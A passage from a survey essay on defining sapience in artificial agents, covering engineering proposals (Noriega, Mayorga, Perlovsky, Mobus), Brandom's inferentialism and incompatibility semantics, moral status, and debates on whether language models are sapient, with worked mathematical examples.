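Assuming responsibility is a more promising criterion. A program could be superb at directing traffic and have no way to answer for a crash it caused. But Noriega doesn't specify what a program has to do to assume responsibility. Keeping a record of its decisions might be enough, though such a record is easy to build and most people wouldn't call it wisdom. Or the program might have to recognise that a decision was wrong and repair the damage.

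### Simple-minded agents in a sandbox

Noriega's third definition is of a "simple-minded agent", which he recommends as a practical starting point. It is an implementation of a sapient system in which some capabilities are defective, missing or badly used, and the designer knows the defects in advance. Noriega connects this with bounded rationality, the idea that real agents decide with limited information and computing power, but in his version the designer chooses the limits.

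He also wants to measure what he calls meta-capabilities, such as an agent's docility towards other agents' commands and its stamina after setbacks. An engineer would then build a sapient system roughly as follows:

1. Take existing AI programs, each good at some things and known to be bad at others.
2. Join them in a regulated multi-agent system, which strictly enforces its rules, so that only permitted behaviour reaches the outside world.
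3. Treat this whole group as one sapient system and place it with others in a "sandbox", an artificial world where the designer can observe every action and change the rules or the population.
4. Adjust the agents and the rules until the system performs well enough for its purpose.

After that, the system can operate in the world by itself. For some medical uses, Noriega thinks the useful product would be the sandbox and its inhabitants together. His example is a group of tiny devices in the body of a patient at high risk of blood clots.

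For example, one agent in this group might propose doses of a clot-dissolving drug while another watches for bleeding and a rule blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Even if the first agent judges doses badly, no dose above the limit will reach the patient. Noriega claims that this arrangement deals with the limits of control and stability that Mayorga pointed out, and that social behaviour overcomes the clumsiness that Skolicki and Arciszewski saw in AI.

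The rule makes the patient safer, but it's a strange way to acquire good judgement. A bank's computer can stop a careless clerk from paying out more than a customer has in the account. Customers never see her mistakes, but she is as careless as before. Noriega answers that the interface that filters behaviour is part of the sapient system, not its environment, so one should assess the clerk and the computer together.

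That seems right for cases the rules cover. When a new drug has no written limit, the patient depends on the agent that is bad at doses. Noriega mentions research on systems that adapt their own rules, which could help, although such a system needs a goal for judging which rules are better.

He also expects the process to be "ideally monotonic", with the system coming closer to sapience as each capability improves. But improving a system's parts doesn't always improve the whole system. For example, two junction programs that became better negotiators might agree to give each other's cars long green lights while everyone else waited.

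### Mayorga's bounds

Mayorga's 2003 framework was an attempt to formalise sapient decision and control by extending computational intelligence and soft computing, which cover techniques such as neural networks and fuzzy logic that work with imprecise information. The programme for a tutorial by Mayorga and Negrete Martínez (2007), *Toward Artificial/Computational Sapience (Wisdom)*, describes "Computational Wisdom" in the same way and pairs it with "MetaBotics", a generalisation of intelligent robotics.

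The mathematical part concerns performance. According to the abstract of Mayorga's *On the Design and Operation of Sapient (Wise) Systems* (2005), criteria for designing and operating sapient systems come from "characterizing matrices". In the 2008 volume, Mayorga bases the criteria on proper bounds for these matrices.

Robot arms, which Mayorga had also worked on, provide a simple example of why an engineer would want a bound. The controller knows the velocity $v$ at which the hand should move and has to find the speeds $\dot{q}$ at which to turn the joints. A matrix $J$, which changes with the arm's position, connects them:

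$$v = J\dot{q}$$

Working backwards from $v$ to $\dot{q}$ is usually easy. But when the arm is almost straight, turning the joints hardly moves the hand outwards at all, so even a slow outward movement requires enormous joint speeds. A standard remedy in robotics, and not necessarily the one Mayorga uses, is

$$\dot{q} = J^{T}\left(JJ^{T} + \lambda^2 I\right)^{-1} v$$

where $J^{T}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns exchanged, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. For a single direction in which the hand moves $s$ metres for each radian of turning, the formula becomes

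$$\dot{q} = \frac{s\,v}{s^2 + \lambda^2}$$

Let the hand's target speed be 0.1 metres per second and let $\lambda$ be 0.1. In a comfortable position with $s = 1$, the exact joint speed is 0.1 radians per second and the formula gives 0.099. With the arm nearly straight and $s = 0.001$, the exact joint speed is 100 radians per second, or about sixteen turns per second, while the formula gives 0.01. For this target, the formula never gives more than 0.5, whatever the arm's position.

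The controller gives up a little accuracy to keep its behaviour within a bound, which does resemble prudence. But the same bound would suit a robot arm used to fit tyres and one used to injure people. Mayorga also offers his criteria for both intelligent and sapient systems, so they can show that a system works well but can't distinguish a sapient system from a merely intelligent one.

### Perlovsky's knowledge instinct

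Perlovsky's chapter connects sapience and consciousness with a "knowledge instinct", an inborn drive to improve one's understanding of the world. He gives the mathematics in a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Perlovsky (2007), *Neural Dynamic Logic of Consciousness*. In his simplified account of vision, the eye sends signals up to the visual cortex while memory sends down an image of what it expects. Perception occurs when the two match. The knowledge instinct drives the mind to improve the match, which Perlovsky measures by a similarity:

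$$L = \prod_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(h)\, l\big(X(n)\mid h\big)$$

where

- $X(n)$ is one of the $N$ signals that come in from below;
- $h$ is one of the $H$ models that the mind could use to explain it;
- $l(X(n)\mid h)$ measures how well the signal fits what that model predicts;
- $r(h)$ measures how likely the object that the model describes is to be present.

The formula adds over the models because any of them might explain a given signal. It multiplies over the signals because the mind has to account for all of them, so the product is zero if any signal fits no model.

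Suppose a machine sorts returned library books by weight. It has received four books, weighing 100, 200, 800 and 900 grams. It has one model for light books and one for heavy books. Each model predicts a typical weight and a spread around it, and $l$ is the height of a bell curve with that centre and spread, with weights measured in units of 100 grams. Both values of $r$ are 1/2.

The machine begins with vague models, which predict 300 and 700 grams with a spread of 300 grams. For the 100-gram book, the light model gives an $l$ of 0.106 and the heavy model 0.018, so the book contributes

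$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.106 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.018 = 0.062$$

to the product. The machine now shares out the book between the models in proportion to how well each explains it:

$$f(h \mid n) = \frac{r(h)\, l(X(n)\mid h)}{\sum_{h'} r(h')\, l(X(n)\mid h')}$$

The light model gets about 86 per cent of this book and the heavy model gets the rest. Each model then moves to the weighted average of its shares, and the spread becomes the typical distance between the books and their models. (Perlovsky's own equations change the models gradually instead of in jumps.)

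| | Light model | Heavy model | Spread | Similarity $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 300 g | 700 g | 300 g | 0.000024 |
| after one round | 270 g | 730 g | 269 g | 0.000029 |
| after four rounds | 150 g | 850 g | 50 g | 0.0034 |

Similarity has increased about 140-fold, and the machine has sorted the books into two kinds without labels. Perlovsky calls this process of sharpening vague models "dynamic logic". He cites a theorem that similarity grows with every step until it reaches a maximum. The result still depends on where the models start. If both had begun at 500 grams, every book would have fitted both equally well, and the models would never have separated.

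Dynamic logic saves a great deal of work on large problems. The machine could have tried all 16 (2⁴) ways to assign four books to two models, but Perlovsky's main example is much larger. It has 3,000 data points from six radar-like scans, of which 18 belong to three moving objects and the rest are clutter. The objects' signals are only half as strong as the clutter. His system found all three tracks in 20 rounds and about a million operations. He estimates that checking every combination would take around $10^{1500}$ operations.

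The system added models as it ran, starting with one track and ending with three. Extra models always improve the fit, so Perlovsky reduces similarity by a penalty that grows with the number of models. Without this penalty, the sorting machine could have a separate model for every book it had weighed and no basis for predicting anything about the next one.

### Is this only learning?

This is a sensible theory of learning, but it seems far too broad as a definition of sapience. Perlovsky himself writes that virtually all learning and adaptive algorithms maximise the correspondence between their internal structure and what they are meant to recognise. If maximising similarity made a system sapient, the sorting machine would be sapient. Perlovsky also says that a system whose similarity rises at every step "enjoys learning", so by his psychological interpretation the sorting machine would enjoy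 learning too.

His theory includes a hierarchy, which the sorting machine lacks. The concepts that one level recognises become the signals for the level above. Edges combine into objects, objects into situations, and the highest models concern the meaning and purpose of life. *Drive for Creativity* (2011) puts more emphasis on the higher levels. At those levels, existing concepts often can't resolve a conflict between what the mind expects and what it finds, and the knowledge instinct then drives the mind to create new ones. The mind also inherits cultural knowledge, but according to *Drive for Creativity*, that knowledge originally came from the instinct.

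A model of a book's weight can be checked by weighing the book, but it is much less clear how to check a model of life's purpose. If it can be checked only against the concepts on the level below, a high similarity shows that a person's outlook is coherent, but a fanatic's outlook can be highly coherent too.

Perlovsky's formula takes the signals as given, which creates a further problem once the agent can choose where to look. An agent that wanted only a good match between its models and its signals could sit in front of a blank wall, which is extremely easy to predict. Perlovsky doesn't intend this, since he introduces the instinct to explain why monkeys and people explore when they have had enough to eat. To account for curiosity, the formula needs an extra term that rewards an agent for seeking out things it can't yet explain, as learning progress does for agents that invent their own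 goals.

### Meaning as value to the agent

The volume's chapter by Sanz and colleagues discusses sapience together with meaning, which is roughly what the sorting machine lacks. It records that a book weighs 850 grams, but the weight has no good or bad consequences for the machine. *Consciousness, Action Selection, Meaning and Phenomenic Anticipation* (Sanz, Hernández and Sánchez-Escribano, 2012) defines the meaning of what an agent perceives as a partition of the agent's possible futures according to their value for the agent.

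Suppose a delivery robot hears a grinding noise in its left wheel. Its model predicts that the wheel will break if it carries on at full speed, that the parcel will arrive late if it slows down, and that the parcel will arrive tomorrow if it turns back. The meaning of the noise is how it divides these futures into good and bad ones for the robot. The same noise would mean almost nothing to a robot that had already made its last delivery.

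This improves on fit alone because it connects knowledge with what matters, and it raises the question of whom it matters to. Sanz and colleagues distinguish an artificial agent's own goals from its owner's, and warn that translating one into the other can be tricky. Their example is an oven that keeps heating a chicken that is already cooked, because it is following a goal that no longer matches what the cook wanted.

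To solve this, they suggest giving the machine experiences of its own, designed so that pursuing the right ones satisfies the customer's requirements. The proposal involves sentience, which most definitions of sapience leave out. But they offer it as an account of consciousness, so it doesn't imply that every sapient agent must feel something.

Without the feelings, the account describes many existing machines. Industrial controllers already predict where various actions would lead, rank the results by a cost function, carry out the first step of the best plan and start again. Sanz and colleagues accept that such controllers have something like access consciousness, in which information is available for guiding action, but deny that they are self-conscious unless the model they use includes the controller itself. Requiring a self-model would exclude many intelligent agents, and an engineer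 could check for one. It still wouldn't show whether the agent values the right futures, since an agent with harmful goals can also have an excellent model of itself.

### Knowledge as a network

In *On plasticity, complexity, and sapient systems*, Mora-Basáñez, Guerra-Hernández and colleagues (2008) start from the premise that sapient agents are a subclass of intelligent agents that is capable of "insight" and "sound judgment". They think engineering criteria are not enough and look to biology. According to their abstract, agents will show complex functions only if they have a complex arrangement of knowledge that develops through experience.

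They have two mathematical properties in mind. In a *small-world* network, a few links take you from any item to almost any other, although most links are between close neighbours. In a *scale-free* network, most items have few links while a handful have very many. The fraction of items with $k$ links falls off roughly as a power of $k$:

$$P(k) \propto k^{-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 2, for example, items with ten links are a hundred times rarer than items with one. Small-world networks also have a high clustering coefficient, which measures how often an item's neighbours are linked to each other. Suppose an agent links "fire" to smoke, heat, cooking and alarm. Those four items could have six links among them. If the agent has three of these, say smoke with alarm, heat with cooking and smoke with cooking, the coefficient for "fire" is 3/6, or 0.5.

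Mora-Basáñez and colleagues model agents that build such networks as they act in an environment. In experiments called pragmatic games, they examine which conditions produce both properties. They relate how the links are distributed to what the agents can sense, and the clustering to the agents' biological motivations, goals, acquired knowledge and focus of attention. This supports the idea that the shape of an agent's knowledge depends on what it needs and attends to, as well as on its environment.

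The word "only" in their claim matters for a definition of sapience, because a complex arrangement may be necessary for insight without being sufficient. The electricity grid of the western United States is a small-world network, but it has no insight. The shape of a network also doesn't depend on whether its contents are true. Replacing every fact in the agent's network with a falsehood, while keeping the links, would leave both properties intact.

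### Mobus on judgement

Mobus, in *A Theory of Sapience*, says much more about what judgement consists of. His subject is the human mind, not artificial agents, and he begins by asking why people keep creating disasters for themselves if they are so clever. Burning fossil fuels, for example, made life far more comfortable and then began to damage the climate. Mobus thinks humans have plenty of intelligence and creativity, which he groups together as cleverness, but too little sapience.

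By sapience he means the brain's capacity for wisdom, which he divides into four components:

- judgement, which guides decisions and draws on a large store of tacit knowledge, the kind people use without being able to state it;
- moral sentiment, which includes empathy, fairness and concern for others;
- systems perspective, which is the ability to see how things affect one another;
- strategic perspective, which deals with the distant future.

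The other three components supply the framework within which judgement works. An engineer who is only clever asks how to get more power from an engine. Systems perspective leads her to ask where the exhaust goes, strategic perspective to ask how much of it there will be in a century, and moral sentiment to care about the people who will breathe it. Judgement then affects which solutions she is willing to consider. Noriega's list omits most of this, since a traffic program could deliberate, innovate and validate without accounting for anyone outside its junction.

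Mobus's theory is also one of the few to offer a real case of high intelligence without much sapience, namely humans. But trouble coordinating could also explain that case. A country that gives up coal alone bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so even wise governments might keep burning it while they wait for the others. Such a failure doesn't prove that anybody judged badly. Mobus would presumably reply that acting for narrow advantage is itself a lack of moral sentiment, but people who care about others still have trouble coordinating.

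Mobus places the seat of sapience in the prefrontal cortex, particularly Brodmann area 10, but warns in *The Neuroscience of Sapience* that mapping sapience onto the brain approaches "extreme conjecture". Some of the groundwork comes from his own simulations of learning in nerve cells. His simulated synapse, the "Adaptrode", keeps memories on short, intermediate and long time scales. It strengthens a link only if one signal arrives shortly before the other, so it learns that the first predicts the second. A robot with such circuits handled a much simpler task than advising a government on energy. It learned that one combination of sound and light meant reward and another meant harm, and it approached or avoided them accordingly.

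Whether a machine could be sapient in Mobus's sense depends partly on his idea of autonomy. He says an autonomous agent isn't bound by strict rules the way a computer running an algorithm is. He adds that two brains can make different decisions from the same information, because different memories have made each of them unique. But the same is true of programs that run on algorithms and learn, such as the two copies of the robot arm that spent a week with different blocks.

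### What makes a judgement sound?

All the proposals that mention good judgement need a standard for it, and results are the natural one. Mobus cites the consequences of people's decisions as evidence that they were unwise. But a single result is poor evidence, because someone who foolishly bets her savings on a horse with a one-in-ten chance may still win.

Noriega's sandbox is useful here because it can present the same situation repeatedly. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of success has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding twice in a row, so luck is unlikely to produce repeated success. Someone still has to decide what counts as success by choosing the performance indicators that Noriega requires.

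Imagine that 900 cars an hour reach a junction on the main road and 100 on a side street, and that the program has two plans:

| Plan | Wait on the main road | Wait on the side street | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| main road first | 20 seconds | 150 seconds | 33 seconds |

Putting the main road first is the sound decision if the indicator is the average wait, but the equal plan is better if it is the longest wait. Once the designers have chosen the indicator, judging soundly just means scoring well on it, which Legg and Hutter would call intelligence. Choosing the indicator seems much more like a matter of wisdom, but under Noriega's definition the designers have already done that.

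Mobus's components at least indicate what a wise chooser would consider, including the drivers on the side street and what they will do after waiting two and a half minutes every morning. But he doesn't say how to weigh these considerations, and small differences in the weights can be decisive over long periods. If we discount future harm by 3 per cent a year, damage worth 1,000 in a century counts as 52 today. At 1 per cent it counts as 370. A new coal plant that causes this damage but brings a benefit of 200 now would be a sound decision at 3 per cent but not at 1 per cent.

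## Definition by answering to reasons, and its use for moral status

According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom, people are sapient because they can respond when asked for their reasons, even if their answers are poor. For example, someone might ask a minister who approves a coal plant why she discounts future harm by 3 per cent a year and not by 1. She may defend the rate, change it, or admit that she copied it from an old report. Brandom developed this account in *Making It Explicit* (1994) to explain what language is, but philosophers now use it to debate whether language models are sapient.

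### What the parrot lacks

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red, and a person beside it says "red" on exactly the same occasions. In Brandom's terms, both have a reliable differential responsive disposition, which only means that they respond differently to red things than to other things. Iron has one too, since it rusts in damp air but not in dry air.

The person also knows what follows from what she said, namely that the thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that drivers should stop if it is a traffic light. She would withdraw the claim if she learned that she was looking at a white wall lit by a red lamp. The parrot can't do any of this, so only she has made a claim, even though its "red" is as accurate as hers.

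*A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) summarises the account as a layer cake with three kinds of being:

- simple performers, such as the parrot, which only respond reliably;
- rational beings, which play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons;
- logical beings, which also have words such as "if" and "not" for stating how claims are connected.

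A rational being can infer "the streets are wet" from "it is raining". A logical being can also say "if it rains, the streets get wet", which other people can dispute. Some critics doubt that a being could be rational without being logical. For a definition of sapient agents, the important boundary is between simple performers and rational beings.

### Keeping score

Speakers in the game have two kinds of status. A speaker has a commitment if she must defend a claim when someone challenges it, and an entitlement if she has the right to make it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that speakers attribute these statuses to one another, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping.

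Suppose that Ana and Ben are sorting floor tiles, each of a single colour, and that Ben can't see the one in Ana's hand.

| What Ana says | Ben's score for Ana |
|---|---|
| "This tile is scarlet." | committed to "scarlet" and to "red", and entitled to both |
| "This tile is green." | committed to "scarlet", "red" and "green", and entitled to none of them |
| "Sorry, it's scarlet. I misread the label." | committed to "scarlet" and "red", and entitled to both again |

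Ben can hold Ana to the claim that the tile is red, even though she only said it was "scarlet". A third person who knows that the lamp over Ana's table is faulty might agree that she is committed to "red" but deny that she is entitled to it. Each player keeps a separate score of these commitments and entitlements, and there is no official scorer. A score also differs from a prediction, because Ben may expect Ana to deny saying "scarlet" and still hold her to the claim.

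Claims can be connected in several ways. A speaker committed to calling something "scarlet" is also committed to calling it "red". A speaker entitled to claim that the sky is full of dark clouds has some entitlement to claim that it will rain, though other evidence can cancel it. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to either rules out entitlement to the other, as with calling the same thing "red" and "green".

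### From incompatibility to entailment

Brandom's formal semantics, which he presented in his John Locke Lectures, derives logic from incompatibility. It starts with a set of sentences and a list, Inc, of the combinations that are incoherent, meaning that nobody could be entitled to all of their members at once. The list must obey a rule called persistence:

$$\text{if } X \in \text{Inc} \text{ and } X \subseteq Y, \text{ then } Y \in \text{Inc}$$

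In other words, adding sentences to an incoherent set never makes it coherent. Two sets are incompatible if they are incoherent together, so the sets incompatible with $X$ are

$$I(X) = \{\,Y : X \cup Y \in \text{Inc}\,\}$$

A set $X$ entails a sentence $q$ if everything incompatible with $q$ is also incompatible with $X$:

$$X \models q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad I(\{q\}) \subseteq I(X)$$

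Take a language with just three sentences: "this tile is scarlet" ($S$), "this tile is red" ($R$) and "this tile is green" ($G$). The incoherent sets are $\{S,G\}$, $\{R,G\}$ and $\{S,R,G\}$. To find what is incompatible with $R$, we add $R$ to each possible set and look for the result on the list:

$$I(\{R\}) = \{\,\{G\},\ \{S,G\},\ \{R,G\},\ \{S,R,G\}\,\}$$

The same procedure for $S$ gives the same four sets. Everything incompatible with "red" is therefore incompatible with "scarlet", so "scarlet" entails "red".

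Since the two lists are identical, "red" also entails "scarlet", which is wrong in English but correct for this tiny language. Its only other colour is green, which conflicts with both, so nothing in the language distinguishes scarlet from red. If we add "this tile is crimson" ($C$), which conflicts with $S$ and $G$ but not with $R$, then "red" no longer entails "scarlet", because the set $\{C\}$ is incompatible with "scarlet" but compatible with "red". "Scarlet" still entails "red", because any set that conflicts with "red" either contains "green", which also conflicts with "scarlet", or is incoherent by itself.

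Negation is defined similarly. A set of sentences is incompatible with "this tile is not red" exactly when it entails "this tile is red", so "scarlet" and "crimson" conflict with "not red", but "green" doesn't. None of these definitions mentions truth or what the sentences refer to.

The example also shows that one new sentence can change what the old ones entail. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this makes meaning unstable, since no two people accept quite the same inferences. Shuhei Shimamura has replied that the linguistic community as a whole settles which inferences are correct. He gave this reply at *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, a conference in Zurich in September 2025 where much of the debate about language models also took place.

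Brandom's formal system, incompatibility semantics, also has problems. Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, dispute his claim that one can work out the meanings of complex sentences step by step from simpler ones. They argue that it rests on an assumption that conflicts with the uses he intended for the system. *Modality in Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* reports a proof that the original system's treatment of necessity collapses into ordinary propositional logic, and repairs this treatment using possible worlds.

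Persistence is also too strict for everyday reasoning. If a library opens on Mondays, "it is Monday" and "the library is shut" seem incompatible, but adding "it is a public holiday" removes the conflict. In Zurich, Ulf Hlobil, who wrote *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* with Brandom, presented a newer semantics that allows for such cases.

Even a perfect version of the semantics wouldn't by itself define a sapient agent, because it describes only the content of claims and sapience depends on what an agent does with them. A very short program could store the tile sentences and the pairs that conflict, and calculate every entailment correctly without ever claiming anything. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom treats the study of content as complementary to the study of use, which concerns what someone must know how to do to count as expressing a given content. Fermüller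 and Hafner also explore a formal model of the game of reasons, which is closer to what a definition of sapience would need.

### Sapience as a ground of moral status

Whether a machine is sapient may affect how people ought to treat it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in a chapter drafted in 2011 and published in a 2014 handbook, use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition of moral status. Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that, for its own sake, there are things we may not do to it. Crushing a collector's rock can be wrong, but only for the collector's sake.

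People commonly propose two properties as grounds for moral status: sentience and sapience. On a common view, many animals have some moral status because they can feel, and humans have a higher one because they are also sapient. If so, an AI system that could feel pain but had no language would have a moral status like that of a mouse, and hurting it would be wrong without a strong reason. A sentient system with the sapience of a normal adult would have the same moral status as a human being. The view has trouble accounting for human infants, who aren't sapient by this standard, and great apes, which may have some elements of sapience.

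Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose that a being's origin makes no difference by itself to its moral status. Two beings that function alike and have the same experiences would have equal status, even if one was born and the other built. If being sapient meant having learned, a robot arm that learned its rules from experience would be sapient and a new copy with identical rules would not, yet by this principle their moral status would be the same. So anyone who wants sapience to ground moral status has a reason not to define sapience by an agent's past.

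In both of their cases, the system can feel. They also raise the possibility of a "sapient zombie", an artificial mind that is sapient, and perhaps a person, but has no experiences. They leave open whether it would have any moral status, and whether that status would equal a sentient person's.

### Robust agency

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses the term "robust agency" in examining which AI systems could be moral patients, beings whose interests others must consider for their own sake. A robust agent sets and pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding versions of the definition also require that the agent can reflect on these states and endorse or reject them, or that it can assess them rationally. The last version is close to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "reason-responsive agent".

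The argument from agency has a moral premise and a factual one. The moral premise is that robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient, even without consciousness. The factual premise is that certain kinds of planning, reasoning and action selection are enough for robust agency, and that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will soon have them. If both premises are true, some AI systems may soon be moral patients.

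The report describes the moral premise as more controversial than the corresponding one about consciousness. Support for it can come from cases where someone seems to be wronged without feeling it, such as a dead woman whose son breaks his promise to publish her last book. But she had feelings when he made the promise. It is much less clear that anything can go badly *for* an agent that has never felt anything, and I don't think the example can settle that. In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) starts from the view that sentient AIs should qualify and asks whether sentience is also necessary. After reviewing nine proposed criteria, he finds a strong case for including some AIs that aren't sentient.

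The factual premise depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. The arm that stacked blocks had data structures called beliefs and goals, and nobody thinks we owe it anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this problem by requiring a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which a system could lack even if it planned very well.

### Can a language model be sapient without being sentient?

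The philosopher Ryan Simonelli argues that sapient machines without feelings already exist. He gave a talk called "Sapience without Sentience" several times in 2025, including at the Zurich conference. Based on the organisers' summary, the argument is roughly this:

1. To have a concept is to have mastered the inferences that involve it.
2. Training on nothing but language can be enough to master those inferences.
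3. Large language models have had this training and have mastered them.
4. Therefore large language models have concepts, and are sapient although they aren't sentient.

At the same conference, André Freitas gave some support to the premise about mastery. He argued that language models aren't yet formal reasoners but are quite decent at material inferences. These inferences, such as the one from "scarlet" to "red", depend on what the words mean rather than on logical form.

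One objection is that understanding "red" takes more than inference, since a competent speaker can also look at a tile and tell that it is red. A model trained only on text can make the inferences but can't see the color, which is the reverse of the parrot's situation. Many inferentialists accept rules that link what people perceive to what they may say, and on that view the model lacks part of the concept.

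Simonelli (2025), in *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, rejects such rules as circular. To state one, we have to identify the relevant perceptual state, which we can only describe as seeing that something is *red*, and that description uses the meaning we were trying to explain. He replaces these rules with inferences about what other people perceive. From "the ball is in front of Ana", "the ball is red" and "the lighting is good", we can infer "Ana sees that the ball is red". A woman blind from birth can make this inference as well as anyone, and it would be strange to deny that she has any concept of red. But she has other senses, so she isn't a perfect parallel.

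Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without ever having sensed anything. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume all held some version of the opposing view, that thought needs the senses. The issue matters less in practice now that many models also process images, although critics can reply that matching pictures with words is still parroting.

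*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) favours an inferentialist reading of language models but finds it hard to reconcile with Brandom's own theory. Brandom gives priority to whole claims, while a model's internal processing isn't made of claims or symbols. The paper leaves open whether this tension can be resolved. It also holds that the models do not describe the structure of the world, and that truth and meaning emerge only in their exchanges with others. Simonelli draws the stronger conclusion that the model itself has the concepts.

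### Does commitment need more than inference?

The harder objections concern responsibility. Bahareh Izadi argued in Zurich that a player in the game of reasons must be able to do three things:

- recognise others as authorities who can hold it to account;
- undertake commitments;
- have a normative standing in the linguistic community.

She argues that language models can do none of them and so are not players. Her argument is compatible with the premise that the models have mastered the inferences, since someone could know every rule of chess and which moves are good without being a player.

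Reto Gubelmann objects that taking part in a practice with norms requires being able to set one's own goals and sometimes violate them. He thinks that crediting software with this ability presupposes mind-body dualism, and that even then the mental half seems unable to have goals. If he is right, an agent can't be sapient in Brandom's sense unless it sets its own goals, which would raise the problem of saying whose goals they are.

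Hlobil comes closest to requiring a living body. He argues that AI systems can't genuinely follow norms unless their nature sets a standard of well-being for them, and he relies partly on the idea that they can't be punished. He also draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a child has only added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her past answers don't show which rule she was following, so they don't make "5" a mistake for 68 + 57.

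The same puzzle applies to language models, because any finite record of their outputs fits many rules. In *Beyond Observable Performance*, Tinto (2026) takes from Kripke the view that meaning depends on public practices with norms. She argues that performing well by external criteria isn't enough for linguistic competence. Her title also includes the word "sanctionability", which suggests that it matters whether others can sanction a speaker for getting something wrong.

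It is unclear how important punishment is. Retraining a model after bad answers looks more like adjusting a clock than fining a driver. But people also sanction someone by no longer believing them. If a witness keeps changing her story, the court stops treating her as entitled to be believed, whether or not she minds. If this kind of sanction is enough, a system with a lasting identity could be subject to it without having any well-being.

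*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues more broadly that the outputs need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds. An inferentialist will reject the first premise, because she thinks a sentence's role in the game explains its meaning, without any need for a prior intention.

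Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom's theory but reaches a conclusion more favourable to AI. He argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent them from being rational agents, and that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone would still have to find out whether a given system can do this.

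### Is scorekeeping more than skilled language use?

One way to test whether a system answers to reasons is to press it to withdraw a claim. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) took Claude Sonnet's short answer to the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read it as a set of commitments. He then pushed the model to use morally loaded terms and, in a second probe, stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". A single answer from one model is weak evidence about language models in general, but the method is sensible.

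A larger test could use a long conversation. Suppose a user says a parcel arrived on Monday, and an assistant concludes that it came before the invoice and that the customer may still return it. Forty messages later, the user corrects the day to Thursday. A good scorekeeper withdraws the conclusions that depended on Monday, keeps those that had other support, and remembers which conclusions the user had independently endorsed. A system that only produces plausible replies may keep repeating the return deadline based on Monday.

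Passing would still depend on skilled language use. This isn't a problem for an inferentialist, who already holds that the parrot and the person differ in skill. But skill comes in degrees. The tile program could easily keep a perfect score for its four sentences, and it is unclear how many sentences an agent must handle, just as it was unclear how many kinds of building Skolicki and Arciszewski's design agents had to know.

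Brandom's account excludes many intelligent agents. A program could control a power station superbly and have no way of making a claim. A forgetful person who says "you're right, I take that back" still qualifies, because she is taking part in the exchange of reasons. The ability to track what speakers are committed and entitled to is therefore not the same as intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, though it would raise an agent's score on their measure in any environment where other speakers matter. A con artist needs this ability as much as an honest dealer does. He knows what he has promised, and he is bound by it even though he never meant to pay.

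### Who decides that an agent is bound?

A con artist is bound by his word because other people have the standing to hold him to it. Tests of his abilities would not reveal this, so *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour alone can't establish that a system takes part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, understanding depends on normative statuses that current language models don't have.

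Users treat chatbots as answerable for what they say. They complain that a chatbot contradicted itself and demand that it explain. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that an algorithm's outputs can trigger scorekeeping in people without the algorithm keeping any score itself. People also shout at printers, so one-sided treatment can't be enough to make something answerable. But parents hold small children to their word before the children fully understand what a promise is, and this is part of how the children learn. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that whether language models participate in linguistic practice depends on the framework one adopts.

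In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who was bound by a chatbot's statement. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and he relied on this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay, so the commitment was the company's. This was a reasonable way to protect the passenger, but it would have been equally reasonable if the chatbot had been an excellent scorekeeper of commitments.

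This creates a problem for using Brandom's account to settle moral status. If an agent is sapient only when a community holds it to its claims, its owners could keep it from being sapient by taking responsibility for everything it says, and so avoid any duties they might owe to a sapient agent. A court that refuses to hear a witness doesn't take away her ability to give reasons, and it would be perverse if the refusal lowered her moral status. For this purpose, it seems better to define sapience by the ability to keep score, accept challenges and withdraw claims. Researchers can test for that ability, and an agent doesn't lose it when others refuse to recognise it.

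## Wisdom as the monitoring of one's own thinking, since 2020

By 2020 the idea that machines need something besides intelligence had returned under the name "artificial wisdom". Its new supporters, mostly psychiatrists, psychologists and philosophers, began with research on wise people, whereas Noriega and Mayorga had looked for sound judgement in engineering criteria. The most developed of the new proposals, from 2026, bases wisdom on metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

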